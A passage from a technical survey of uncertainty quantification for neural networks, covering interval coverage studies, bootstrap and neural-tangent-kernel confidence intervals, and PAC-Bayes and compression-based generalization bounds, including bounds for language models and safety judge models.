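| Dataset (training cases) | Dropout | Deep ensemble | Variational | Conformal |
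|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (500) | 84% | 56% | 77% | 87% |
| Concrete strength (500) | 59% | 39% | 55% | 59% |
| Robot arm (500) | 85% | 69% | 72% | 90% |
| Energy efficiency (200) | 92% | 81% | 86% | 92% |
| Yacht resistance (100) | 76% | 89% | 80% | 71% |

Most of the Bayesian intervals were too narrow, and the ensemble had the lowest coverage on four datasets but the highest on the fifth. Conformal coverage on concrete was surprising, at 59%. Zhan and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage varies between datasets, but the rank argument rules out an average that low if the calibration and test cases are exchangeable. A likely cause is the test set, a fixed 30% of the data that may have differed from the rest. If so, the other methods were also tested on somewhat unfamiliar inputs.

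Intervals can also be too wide. *Beyond Car Sharing* (2026), which estimates how much computing power vehicles can contribute to a network, found that 95% intervals covered 98.1% of cases for an ensemble and 99.0% for dropout. A Bayesian network's coverage was off by a median of 0.79 percentage points at that level, partly because the researchers had tuned its scale for the 95% interval. Averaged over all levels, its coverage was off by 13.2 points. In *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (2026), coverage of 90% bands on seven forecasting datasets missed the target by an average of 3.2 points for the study's own Bayesian model, 4.9 for dropout and 6.1 for ensembles, though dropout came closest at the 70% level.

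Gibson, Tipton and colleagues (2026), in *Ribbon*, trained a network with ten hidden neurons on noisy values of a sine curve between −π and π. They then checked how often 90% bands contained the true curve, both in that range and between 4 and 6, where there were no training data. They repeated the experiment ten times.

| Method | Coverage, familiar inputs | Coverage, unfamiliar inputs | Extra computing time |
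|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 18% | 37% | 2.1 s |
| Dropout | 88% | 0% | 0.4 s |
| Laplace | 75% | 75% | 0.01 s |
| Long-run sampling | 82% | 96% | 19 s |
| Ribbon | 90% | 86% | 0.03 s |

Ribbon, Gibson and colleagues' own method, estimates how the trained network would change if each training case counted for a little more or less. They set its one adjustable constant using held-out data, which helps explain its coverage on familiar inputs. They warn against generalizing from the ensemble's poor result, because networks this small can't differ much from one another. On California house prices, their ensemble had about the same coverage as dropout and Ribbon, and the Laplace intervals were too wide. The dropout result fits Grefsrud and colleagues' earlier finding that good calibration on familiar inputs may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

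### When a credible interval has its stated coverage

If the true function were a random draw from the prior and the noise model were right, an exact 95% credible interval would contain the truth in 95% of such draws. But nobody believes that real data, such as house prices, come from a network with independent normal weights. People usually justify using this prior by arguing that enough data make it irrelevant.

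By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, if a model is correct, has a fixed number of constants and meets some regularity conditions, the posterior approaches a normal curve around the best-fitting constants as the data grow, and credible intervals become confidence intervals. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) illustrates this with a coin-like experiment and a mild prior favouring a success rate of one half. The posterior mean is 0.79 after 9 successes in 10 trials, well below the observed rate of 0.9, but rises to 0.898 after 900 successes in 1,000.

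Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *Position*, object that this theorem hardly applies to modern networks. These often have more weights than training cases, so the prior still affects the result, and there is little guidance on how to choose it. They also cite a 2020 finding by Florian Wenzel and colleagues that Bayesian networks predict better when the calculation counts the evidence more than once, which should not help if the prior and the noise model are right. They conclude that the posterior is only a weighted ensemble. On this view, a 95% range contains 95% of the ensemble's answers but need not contain the truth 95% of the time.

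More data do not correct a wrong noise model either. *Variational bagging* (2025) explains that the posterior then settles to a width that generally differs from the actual sampling error. Suppose an analyst estimates an average price and assumes a standard deviation of 20,000 when it is really 40,000. Her 95% interval is half as wide as it should be and contains the true average only 67% of the time, whether she has 100 sales or a million. For a neural network, the approximation adds further errors.

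### Theorems for sparse networks

One reply is to prove coverage for particular networks and priors. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning*, Wang and Ročková (2020) study ReLU networks with a prior that sets most weights below the last layer to exactly zero. The true function must be smooth to some degree but does not have to be a network. They prove that credible intervals for the average of the function over the observed inputs approach correct coverage as the data grow, even if the analyst does not know how smooth the function is.

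They prove the same for the average of the squared function, but only if the function's smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives it has, is greater than half the number of inputs. That threshold is 1.5 for a house with three features but more than 75,000 for a small colour photograph. Neither result covers the prediction for a single house, and both proofs concern the exact posterior, which no one can compute for large networks.

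Franssen and Szabó (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for nonparametric regression using Empirical Bayesian neural networks*, quantify uncertainty about the whole function with a method that is easier to compute. They train a network on half the data, remove its last layer and treat the outputs of the layer below as fixed features. They use the other half to compute a posterior over the weights that combine these features. A credible ball contains all functions within some average distance of the estimate. Franssen and Szabó prove that such balls reach the desired coverage for large samples if the analyst enlarges them by a constant times the cube of log n. The proof assumes a sparse network, nearly unrelated features and training that comes close to the lowest possible loss.

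In their simulations with ordinary dense networks, the 95% balls without the enlargement contained the true function in none of 1,000 runs, at any sample size from 1,000 to 50,000. Enlarged by a factor of log n, or about 7 to 11, they contained it in 93% to 100% of runs. The theorem therefore supports Melev and Kauermann's objection as much as it answers it, because the Bayesian sets failed without the enlargement.

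*The surrogate Gibbs-posterior of a corrected stochastic MALA* (2023) extends such results to networks drawn by a corrected Langevin method, if the error from noise is larger than the error from the network's inability to match the true function exactly.

### Conformal calibration on top

The other reply is to use the posterior to determine the shape of the error bars and fresh data to set their size. Melev and Kauermann recommend calibrating the predictive distribution on held-out cases, and Simeone and Romano present conformal prediction as the way to get a guarantee from a finite sample.

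For house prices, the analyst can divide each of 99 calibration errors by the Bayesian standard deviation for that house. If the model were right, the 90th smallest ratio would be about 1.64. If it is 2.1 instead, the Bayesian intervals were too narrow, and the new ones extend 2.1 standard deviations either side of the prediction. That gives ±84,000 for the standard flat and ±110,000 for the villa. The rank argument guarantees that these intervals have 90% coverage on average, whatever the prior.

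The guarantee applies only to houses like those in the calibration data. In the sine experiment, dropout came close to its target on familiar inputs, so calibration would have barely changed its bands and would probably have left them wrong between 4 and 6.

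## Confidence intervals from the statistics of training

Conformal prediction gives a range for the next outcome, but many users want the average outcome for cases like theirs. For example, a hospital that ranks patients by risk of readmission needs an estimate of that risk, but a conformal set can only contain "readmitted", "not readmitted" or both. *Inference for Deep Neural Network Estimators in Generalized Nonparametric Models* (Meng and Li, 2025) therefore treats the network as a statistical estimator, like a sample mean or a fitted line. The confidence interval then comes from how much the fit would vary with new data and random seeds.

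*Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2023) divides the error in the estimated average into three parts. Data variability comes from which training sample was drawn, and procedural variability comes from the random choices made in training. Approximation error would remain even with unlimited data and no procedural variability. Retraining can reveal the first two but not the third, so these methods need the approximation error to be small.

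### Retraining on resampled data

The bootstrap imitates collecting new data. A program draws 50,000 times at random with replacement from 50,000 house sales, so some sales appear several times and about 37% do not appear. It retrains the network on this sample, records the predicted price of the house in question, and repeats this perhaps 200 times. The spread of the predictions estimates the sampling variation. The jackknife instead leaves out one sale at a time, which would take 50,000 training runs.

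A version called jackknife+ also gives prediction intervals a distribution-free guarantee. With a 90% target, coverage is proven to be at least 80% and is usually about 90% in practice. In *Fast, Distribution-free Predictive Inference for Neural Networks with Coverage Guarantees*, Gao, Raskutti and Willet (2023) try to avoid retraining the network for each omitted case. They train it once, with added noise to limit the influence of any single case, and approximate it by a linear model near its final weights. Only the linear model is then refitted each time. This saved much of the computing time in simulations with 100 training cases, but it weakens the guarantee. With the noise settings they used, the minimum coverage guaranteed by their formula is at most 37%.

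Besides taking a lot of computation, repeated retraining can produce intervals of the wrong width. *Uncertainty Quantification in CNN Through the Bootstrap of Convex Neural Networks* (2026) points out that nobody knows whether each retraining has reached the best fit, and that runs which stop at worse fits can make the intervals too wide. Overfitting can instead make them too narrow. The paper proposes bootstrapping convex networks, for which any minimum of the loss is the lowest one. Transfer learning, which reuses what another network has learned, extends the method to ordinary networks.

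### Counting seed noise once

Ben Arie and Gorfine (2024), in *Confidence Intervals and Simultaneous Confidence Bands Based on Deep Learning*, show that a simple bootstrap counts seed noise twice. Let v₁ be the variance due to the data and v₂ the variance due to the seed. If the two sources of variation are uncorrelated, a single network's prediction has variance v₁ + v₂. The simple bootstrap measures how far each retrained prediction lies from the original one. Both predictions contain seed noise, so the result is v₁ + 2v₂. If the standard deviations are 3,000 for the data and 4,000 for the seed, the correct total standard deviation is 5,000, but the bootstrap gives about 6,400.

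To solve this, they train 100 networks on the original data with different seeds and measure the distances from the average prediction instead. Averaging removes 99% of the seed variance from the reference point. With 200 resamples, the method takes 300 training runs.

Ben Arie and Gorfine tested the corrected bootstrap on survival curves, which give the probability that a patient is still alive at each point in time. A confidence band covers the truth only if it contains the whole true curve. In five artificial populations, with samples of 1,000 to 10,000, the simple bootstrap gave bands that were too wide and covered the truth more often than intended. The corrected bands had coverage reasonably close to the target, though one population required a network with six layers. In the journal version, they add that coverage falls short by up to 8% if the network is not deep enough to keep its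 bias small.

The whole analysis took 52 to 210 minutes on four medical datasets with 1,904 to 8,873 patients. That is practical for small networks, but few organizations could repeat a training run of several weeks 300 times.

### Very wide networks behave like linear models

A theory of training could replace some of these repetitions. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler provided one for very wide networks in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). If the weights stay close to their random starting values θ₀, the output is approximately linear in them:

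f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f(x, θ₀) lists how strongly each weight affects the output for input x. These numbers are fixed features of the input, and training becomes a linear regression on them. The neural tangent kernel K(x, x′) is the dot product of the lists for x and x′.

The weights stay close to their starting values because small changes to many weights can add up to a large change in the output. If the summed output of a layer of N neurons is divided by √N, moving one weight by a small amount changes the output by roughly that amount divided by √N. If N weights each move by 1/√N and their effects add up, the output changes by about 1. With 10,000 neurons, each weight moves by only about 0.01. According to the summary of the theorem in *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019), the kernel approaches a fixed limit during training as the widths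 of the layers go to infinity.

Suppose the program minimizes the squared error in very small steps until it converges, with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from θ₀. For n training cases, Huang and colleagues give the trained network's prediction as

s(x) + kᵀ(K + λnI)⁻¹(y − s)

where s(x) is the untrained network's output for x, and s lists its outputs for the training inputs. The other symbols have the same roles as in the Gaussian process formula of the previous section, but the covariances now come from the neural tangent kernel. The seed affects the prediction only through the untrained network. The rest is a standard regression, and existing theorems show that its sampling error approaches a normal curve as the data grow.

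### Removing seed noise with one extra network

The formula led Huang and colleagues to what they call the procedural-noise-correcting predictor:

1. Train a network on the real data from random starting weights.
2. Train a second network from the same starting weights on the same inputs, but with every outcome set to zero.
3. Subtract the second network's prediction from the first.

To see why this works, write A for kᵀ(K + λnI)⁻¹. The first network predicts s(x) + A(y − s) and the second predicts s(x) − As, so the difference is Ay, which does not depend on the starting weights. For example, suppose there is one training sale at 300,000 and A is 0.8. With prices in thousands, starting outputs of 10 for the new house and 20 for the training house lead to predictions of 234 and −6. Starting outputs of −5 and 15 lead to 223 and −17. The difference is 240 both times. (Zero is the right label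 if untrained networks output zero on average. For other starting distributions, the method uses their average output.)

An infinitely large deep ensemble would give the same prediction, but an ensemble of five still has a fifth of the seed variance. In a test with 16 inputs and 1,024 training cases, the mean squared error was 0.0032 for one network, 0.0012 for an ensemble of five and 0.0007 for the corrected pair.

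To construct a confidence interval, the analyst can split the data in half and train a corrected pair of networks on each half, for four networks in all. The difference between the two predictions shows how much the result varies with the data. If S is their standard deviation, the interval extends q·S/√2 to either side of their average, where q comes from Student's t-distribution. Huang and colleagues prove that the coverage approaches exactly 95% as the data grow. But two predictions give a poor estimate of the variance, so q is 12.7 instead of the usual 1.96. On average, the interval is about five times as wide as it would be if the variance were known. With five batches and ten networks, it is only about a third wider. For small datasets, Huang and colleagues recommend training one pair on all the data and at least one more pair on a bootstrap sample.

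The experiments tested both methods with 2 to 16 inputs and 128 to 1,024 training cases. The networks had two hidden layers with 32 neurons per training case. Each experiment ran 100 times. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true value at one fixed input.

| Method | Lowest coverage | Highest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected pairs on batches | 95% | 99% |
| Corrected pairs with the bootstrap | 97% | 100% |
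| Dropout | 86% | 99% |

With two inputs, the average width of the batch intervals fell by about the factor of √8 that the theory predicts, from 0.044 to 0.015, as the sample grew eightfold. However, the task was easy because the true function was a sum of sines over inputs between 0 and 0.2, where a sine is almost a straight line, and the test point lay in the middle of the data. On some of the other datasets, a few intervals fell short of their target.

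### Networks that learn their features

The theory describes networks whose features stay fixed during training, but in practice a network's features usually change. Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, tested whether the two kinds of network behave alike by generating 1,000 cases from a neural tangent kernel and comparing kernel regression with networks of 10,000 neurons per layer. The typical error was about 0.063 for the matching kernel, 0.207 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.192 for a network with two. Adding the second layer reduced the network's error by 7% but hardly changed the kernel's.

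Some of the gap may reflect unfinished training, since the theory assumes infinitely many infinitely small steps. Even so, the formula gave the wrong error for these networks. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Lénaïc Chizat and others, in which image networks performed worse when their weights stayed close to the starting values, the condition under which the theory is most accurate.

Ballarin, Gonon and Grigoryeva (2026), in *Statistical Inference with Ill-Conditioned Random Weight Neural Network Sieves*, study networks whose features really are fixed, because the hidden layer keeps its random weights and only the output layer learns. This makes the model exactly linear, but it brings back the problem of the matrix without an inverse. As neurons are added, their outputs become increasingly redundant, and the data determine some combinations of weights less and less well. They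 prove that no choice of hidden weights within the paper's limits avoids this, so the result also covers shallow networks that learn their features.

They add a penalty on large weights and show that they can construct a confidence interval if the data determine the quantity of interest and the errors from the penalty and the approximation are small. The data need not determine every combination well. This makes inference possible for a network with redundant weights, but the intervals still apply only to networks with random hidden layers.

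### Averages estimated with the help of a network

Economists have found a way to use feature-learning networks without a detailed theory of how they learn. *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference* (Farrell, Liang and Misra, 2018) uses networks in an intermediate step towards a confidence interval for a population average. In its example, a retailer wants to know how much mailing a catalogue adds to average spending. If the catalogues went mostly to loyal customers, comparing recipients with everyone else would exaggerate the effect.

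The networks estimate three functions of a customer's characteristics x: spending with a catalogue, μ₁(x); spending without one, μ₀(x); and the probability of receiving one, p(x). For a recipient who spent y, the estimated spending with a catalogue is

μ₁(x) + (y − μ₁(x)) / p(x)

and for anyone else it is μ₁(x). A similar formula with μ₀ and 1 − p gives the spending without a catalogue. The average difference between the two over all customers is the estimated effect.

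The second term corrects the network's errors. If μ₁ is $1 too high for everyone and p is right, the correction averages −$1/p(x) among recipients. Since a share p(x) of similar customers are recipients, it averages −$1 overall and cancels the error. When both functions are somewhat wrong, the remaining error is roughly the product of their errors. With 10,000 customers, two errors of 0.1 leave an error of about 0.01. If each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), the product shrinks faster than the sampling error, which is proportional to n^(−1/2). The standard formula for the confidence interval of an average then applies, provided x captures everything that affected both spending and who received a catalogue.

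Farrell and colleagues applied the method to 292,657 customers, two thirds of whom had been randomly chosen to receive a catalogue. Across eight network designs, the estimated increase in average spending ranged from $2.37 to $2.61, and the first design had a 95% interval from $2.27 to $2.93. The plain difference in average spending between the two groups was $2.56, and the standard deviations they report imply an interval of about ±$0.33, which is just as wide. The method therefore agreed with a reliable answer, but the experiment does not show that the networks improved on it. When the researchers randomly labelled half of the customers without a catalogue as recipients, the estimated effect was close to the correct value of zero.

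In simulations with 10,000 cases, the 95% intervals covered the true average effect 90% to 96% of the time, including when treatment depended on the customer's characteristics. Dropout and similar techniques sometimes increased the bias and widened the intervals. *Semiparametric M-estimation with overparameterized neural networks* (2025) extends this kind of inference to networks with more weights than training cases. Its 95% intervals for two coefficients covered the true values 93% to 99% of the time with samples of 500 to 2,000.

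The proof by Farrell and colleagues requires very smooth functions. Up to logarithmic factors, their bound on the network's squared error shrinks as n^(−β/(β+d)), where β is the number of derivatives of the true function and d is the number of continuous inputs. The proof needs the error itself to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), which the bound guarantees only if β is greater than d, so 100 continuous inputs would require more than 100 derivatives. The simulated functions all had infinitely many derivatives, so the good coverage in simulations doesn't show what happens when the smoothness assumption fails.

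### Intervals for one patient's average outcome

A doctor cannot infer a particular patient's risk from an average effect. To estimate that risk, Meng and Li train many networks on random subsamples and average their predictions. They estimate the variance from how the predictions change depending on which cases are in each subsample, a method related to the jackknife. They apply this approach to the risk of readmission to intensive care.

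Their theory relaxes the smoothness requirement by assuming that the true function is built in stages from simpler ones. One of their examples has 24 inputs, but each component function takes at most four. If the component functions have two derivatives, the squared error can shrink roughly as n^(−1/2), compared with n^(−1/7) for an arbitrary function of 24 inputs that is equally smooth. For 10,000 patients, these factors are 0.01 and 0.27. This may explain why networks can learn from realistic amounts of data, but a hospital cannot easily check whether readmission risk has this structure.

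Bias is a more serious problem for a single patient than for a corrected average. A 95% interval has 92% coverage if the bias is half a standard error, and 83% if it is a full standard error. More data reduce coverage further if the standard error shrinks faster than the bias. *Beyond Consistency* (2026), which develops intervals for networks that predict relative risk in survival data, therefore requires the bias to become negligible. It also requires training to come close enough to the best possible fit, because the interval does not account for errors from incomplete optimization.

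*Confidence Interval Construction and Conditional Variance Estimation with Dense ReLU Networks* (Madrid Padilla, Madrid Padilla and colleagues, 2024) removes the requirement that most weights be zero. Its method bootstraps ordinary dense networks and uses held-out data to set the interval's width. The guaranteed coverage is an average over randomly drawn inputs, so it may not hold for a particular patient, and the method assumes that each network is the exact best fit to its data. *Calibration Prediction Interval for Non-parametric Regression and Neural Networks* (2025) considers a similar condition for guaranteed finite-sample coverage and calls the guarantee "hardly achievable in practice".

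Meng and Li's theorem concerns the best fit among networks with few nonzero weights, none larger than 1. Finding that fit is much harder than fitting the training data perfectly with a large, unrestricted network, which is often possible. A low training loss does not show how close a network has come to the best restricted fit.

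## Bounds on average error from generalization theory

Unlike the confidence intervals in the last section, generalization bounds don't depend on assumptions about the unknown function or on how close training came to the best fit. Each bound is a network's error rate on its training data plus a margin for overfitting, and it gives an upper limit on the average error on new cases from the same source. Some theorists also use these bounds to test explanations of why networks work on new data. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, write that "in order to explain generalization, we need nonvacuous bounds". A bound of 150% is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%, so a theory that gives only this bound doesn't explain why a network's actual rate is 5%.

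The margin grows with the complexity of the network, so the main problem is how to measure complexity.

### Networks that fit random labels

The classical measures grow with the number of weights. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed why these measures fail for deep networks. They randomly relabeled the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. A network with 1.6 million weights still learned every label.

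With the true labels, the same network classified 100% of the training photographs and 86% of the test photographs correctly. With random labels, its training accuracy was still 100%, but its test accuracy was 10%, the level expected by chance. The gap between training and test accuracy was therefore 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones, although the network, the training method and the number of photographs were the same. A bound that depends only on those three things has to allow for a gap of 90 points, so even with the true labels it can't guarantee test accuracy better than chance.

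Rademacher complexity, a classical measure, is how well the best function in a class can match random labels, which is almost what this experiment tested. The bound becomes trivial when the match is perfect. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n cases with d inputs each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, far fewer than their network had.

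Common techniques against overfitting do not explain the difference. Randomly cropping the photographs and penalizing large weights raised test accuracy only from 86% to 89%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues against the explanation that training can reach only a small, simple subset of the functions the network could represent, since training would then have failed to fit the random labels.

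### Bounds that grow with more data

Theorists next tried measures based on the size of the weights or their distance from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested such bounds on a five-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. As the number of training examples m grew, the test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), but the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data would cut the error by a factor of about 2.7 and raise the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. In these tests the weights were updated after every example, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

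These bounds are also enormous. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) reports a recent bound of 3.8 × 10²¹ percent on the error rate of a CIFAR-10 network whose test error is 5.84%.

Nagarajan and Kolter blame uniform convergence, the technique behind these bounds. It requires the training error and the true error to be close for every function in a class at once. They construct examples, including a wide ReLU network, in which training always returns a network whose true error is at most a small ε. They prove that uniform convergence cannot guarantee a gap between training and true error smaller than 1 − ε, even if the class contains only these accurate networks.

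That can happen only if, for a typical training set, some network trained on other data misclassifies almost all of that set despite being accurate on new cases. Nagarajan and Kolter explain that the boundary between classes can be simple on a large scale but have microscopic irregularities that affect nearly every case in one particular dataset and almost no new cases.

The proof covers constructed examples and leaves open whether uniform convergence works when training includes a penalty on large weights. But it also shows that PAC-Bayes bounds, the type behind most later progress, fail in these examples. Researchers have obtained useful bounds mainly by simplifying or randomizing the network first.

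### Counting bits instead of weights

A network with a million weights may be simple enough to reconstruct from a short computer file. Only a limited number of networks have files that short, which restricts how much training can overfit by choosing among them.

If an analyst fixes a network before seeing n independent cases, then by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that its true error rate exceeds the observed rate by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). But training chooses the network after seeing the data, so the bound must hold at once for every network it could have chosen.

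To achieve this, the analyst fixes a code in advance, meaning a rule that turns strings of bits into networks. No string in the code may be the beginning of another. She then allows each network a failure probability of δ × 2^(−L), where L is the length of its string. By Kraft's inequality, the numbers 2^(−L) add up to at most 1, so the total probability of any failure is at most δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δ × 2^(−L) and solving for t gives a bound that holds for every network in the code, with probability at least 1 − δ:

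average error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

For a million weights of 32 bits each, 50,000 training cases and 95% confidence, the margin is about 1,500 percentage points, so the bound is vacuous. With a code of 10,000 bits, the margin is 26 points, so a network with a training error of 5% has a true error of at most 31%. A margin of 5 points would require a code of about 360 bits.

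The margin falls below 100 points only if the code is shorter than about 2.9 bits per training case. A network that has memorized random labels in ten classes can't meet this limit, because each label contains 3.3 bits of information. A network that has learned the true labels may have a much shorter code. The bound can therefore distinguish between the two networks of Zhang and colleagues, even though they have the same number of weights.

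### PAC-Bayes bounds

The bound above is a special case of a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The analyst chooses a prior distribution P over networks before seeing the data. After training, she may choose any other distribution Q. In the version that Bazinet and colleagues state, the following holds for all Q at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

average error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n))

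KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much Q differs from the prior P. If Q is a single network with prior probability 2^(−L), the divergence is L ln 2, as in the compression bound.

Using a distribution over weights can make the margin smaller because the weights need not be exact. Suppose the prior for a weight is uniform between −1 and 1, and the network works equally well for any value between 0.2 and 0.7. If Q is uniform over that range, which is a quarter as wide as the prior's, the weight adds ln 4 to the divergence. This is equivalent to 2 bits, whereas storing the weight exactly might take 32.

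A PAC-Bayes bound is valid for any prior chosen without the data, and a poor choice only makes the margin larger, whereas a wrong prior can make a Bayesian credible interval wrong.

### From small classifiers to language models

Dziugaite and Roy trained Q by minimizing the bound itself, extending a 2001 idea of John Langford and Rich Caruana. This gave non-vacuous bounds for networks with millions of weights and only tens of thousands of training examples. The bounds apply to a randomized classifier that draws its weights from Q, not to a single network with fixed weights.

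Later work returned to single networks with short codes. Bazinet and colleagues trace this work from Wenda Zhou and others, who used code length in 2019, to Sanae Lotfi and others. In 2022, Lotfi's group trained only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random matrix expanded into changes to all the weights. In 2024, they extended the method to language models.

Language models predict the next token, a word or part of a word, and successive tokens are not independent. Marc Finzi and others proved a bound in 2025 that allows for this, which Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, restate. It limits the average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct token:

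average loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C

V is the vocabulary size, and Σ depends on how much the loss varies. C is approximately L ln 2 divided by the number of training tokens. The bound applies after a slight smoothing of the model's probabilities.

Finzi's group compressed models by storing each weight in 4 bits. Developers who want the lowest loss for a given amount of computation train on about 20 tokens per weight. C is then 0.14 for a model of any size, because the code and the training data both grow in proportion to the number of weights. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the terms without Σ add 2.0 to the loss, which is equivalent to dividing the typical probability of the correct token by more than seven.

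### Requential coding

Storing weights in fewer bits ignores how much the model has learned. A model with a billion weights that has seen only a few sentences must have a short description, but its weights still fill a large file. The code that Qiu and colleagues propose instead records the training process:

1. Start with two identical models, a teacher and a student, and train the teacher on real text.
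2. At each step, draw many candidate batches of text from the student, using a random number generator with a known seed.
3. Accept one candidate, using a rule that makes the accepted batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution. Record only its position in the list of candidates.
4. Train the student on that batch and repeat.

Anyone with the starting weights, the seed and the recorded positions can rerun the student's training and get exactly the same student, without the teacher or the real text. On average, each position takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits plus a small overhead. If the teacher gives a batch a probability of 1/128 and the student gives it 1/1,024, its position takes about 3 bits before overhead, because the teacher's probability is 8 times as high. Encoding the batch itself with the student's probabilities would take 10 bits.

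This calculation doesn't depend on the number of weights. A larger model also learns more from each token, so the student stays closer to the teacher and the positions take fewer bits. Qiu and colleagues found that larger models needed shorter codes to reach the same loss, even as the number of weights grew about a hundredfold. At 20 tokens per weight, the code took close to one bit per weight, and less in larger models. At exactly one bit per weight, the terms without Σ add 0.64 to the loss instead of 2.0.

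The resulting bounds cover models with up to a billion weights and become tighter as the models grow. They are tighter than the bounds that 4-bit storage would give even if it lost no accuracy. In one series of models, trained on two billion characters to predict text one character at a time, the guaranteed loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. Guessing uniformly among the 96 characters gives a loss of 4.56.

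Qiu and colleagues calculate the code's length without writing the code down, because finding the right candidates would take a number of draws that grows exponentially with the divergence. The theorem requires only that the code exist. Calculating its length takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training.

The bound applies to the student, not to the teacher that learned from real text, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to use the student. The guaranteed loss is an average over the passages that preceded each token in the training text, with only the next token drawn afresh, so it differs from the loss on entirely new documents.

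### Extending a bound to the original network

Bazinet and colleagues show how to transfer an error bound from a simple network to the one people want to use. If the two networks give different answers on at most 10% of cases, their error rates differ by at most 10 percentage points. Estimating the rate of disagreement requires fresh cases but not their correct answers, so the data are easier to collect.

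The result can still be loose. On CIFAR-10, the original network had a test error of 5.84%. A compressed network had a test error of 14.95% and a bound of 20.15%. Adding the limit on disagreement gave a bound of 35.06% for the original network. On handwritten digits, where the networks rarely disagreed, the corresponding bound was 3.45% for a network with a test error of 0.50%.

Bazinet and colleagues first trained the compressed CIFAR-10 network on half of the training set in the ordinary way, then encoded only a correction learned from the rest. The correction took about 0.03 kilobytes and improved the network only slightly, if at all, so computing the bound was close to testing a finished network on data it had not seen.

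### Small corrections to large models

Other recent bounds also treat a pretrained model as given and count only the bits needed to describe a correction to it. This is valid if the model's developers did not use the data from which the bound is computed. That condition is hard to check for public benchmarks when the developers do not publish their training data.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) apply the idea to language models that learn by trial and error on tasks where a program can check the answer. They train a teacher with a large correction to Qwen3.5-4B, which has four billion weights. They then train a student to imitate the teacher by adjusting only 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The model's answers are partly random, so the proof treats the random numbers behind each answer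 as an extra input that does not depend on the model.

Zhu and colleagues estimated accuracy from 64 answers to each of 4,096 problems. The table shows the code lengths and the margins that their formula gives at 95% confidence.

| Task | Training problems | Code length (bits) | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
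| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the measured accuracy of the model before this training. This is strong evidence that the model learned something that carries over to new problems of the same kind. The short code reduced accuracy, and the students kept 84% to 97% of the teachers' accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues trained the small correction directly, without a teacher, the guaranteed accuracy was 15 points lower on average.

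*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds the error rate of judges, which are language models that classify another model's answers as safe or unsafe. The paper's smallest correction to a 32-layer model has one adjustable number per layer. Each number takes 2 bits and a common scale takes 16, for a total of 80 bits. The table compares such tiny corrections with LoRA, a standard one, for the judge Qwen3Guard 8B. The bounds hold with 95% confidence.

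| Benchmark | Training cases | Test error, LoRA | Test error, tiny correction | Bound, tiny correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 9.7% | 15.8% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 10.7% | 14.3% | 26.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 11.2% | 15.1% | 17.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.1% | 16.2% | 16.9% |

With 300,000 cases, the bound is less than one percentage point above the measured error. The LoRA judge is more accurate on every benchmark, but its bound is always 100% because its code is too long. A developer who wanted a guarantee from the training data would have to accept the less accurate judge.

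*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) corrects a model with a prompt, leaving the model itself unchanged, and searches for the best prompt for recognizing hate speech. The prior is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt, so a short, natural question has a short code. "Is this hate speech?" takes about 25 bits. Its test error was 11.2%, and the bound at 90% confidence was 46.8%, barely below the 50% error of a coin toss. A long, detailed prompt that the search had optimized for accuracy took 120 bits. With the same number of cases, its bound would be 95%, although its test error was 14.1%.

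### Why not use a test set?

A developer who keeps some data out of training can get a tighter bound with much less work. The network is then fixed before anyone looks at the held-out cases, so the code length in the compression bound is zero. Suppose that 5,000 of 50,000 cases are available for testing. The margin at 95% confidence is then 1.7 percentage points, whatever the size of the network. To match this using all 50,000 cases for training, the developer would need a code of 39 bits. (The test-set interval in the opening section was narrower still, because it used twice as many cases and a formula suited to low error rates.)

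Experiments by Bazinet and colleagues support the objection. Their tightest error bound for the original CIFAR-10 network was 17.36%, about half the bound from the compressed network. They obtained the 17.36% bound by training a second network on a random part of the data and testing it on the rest.

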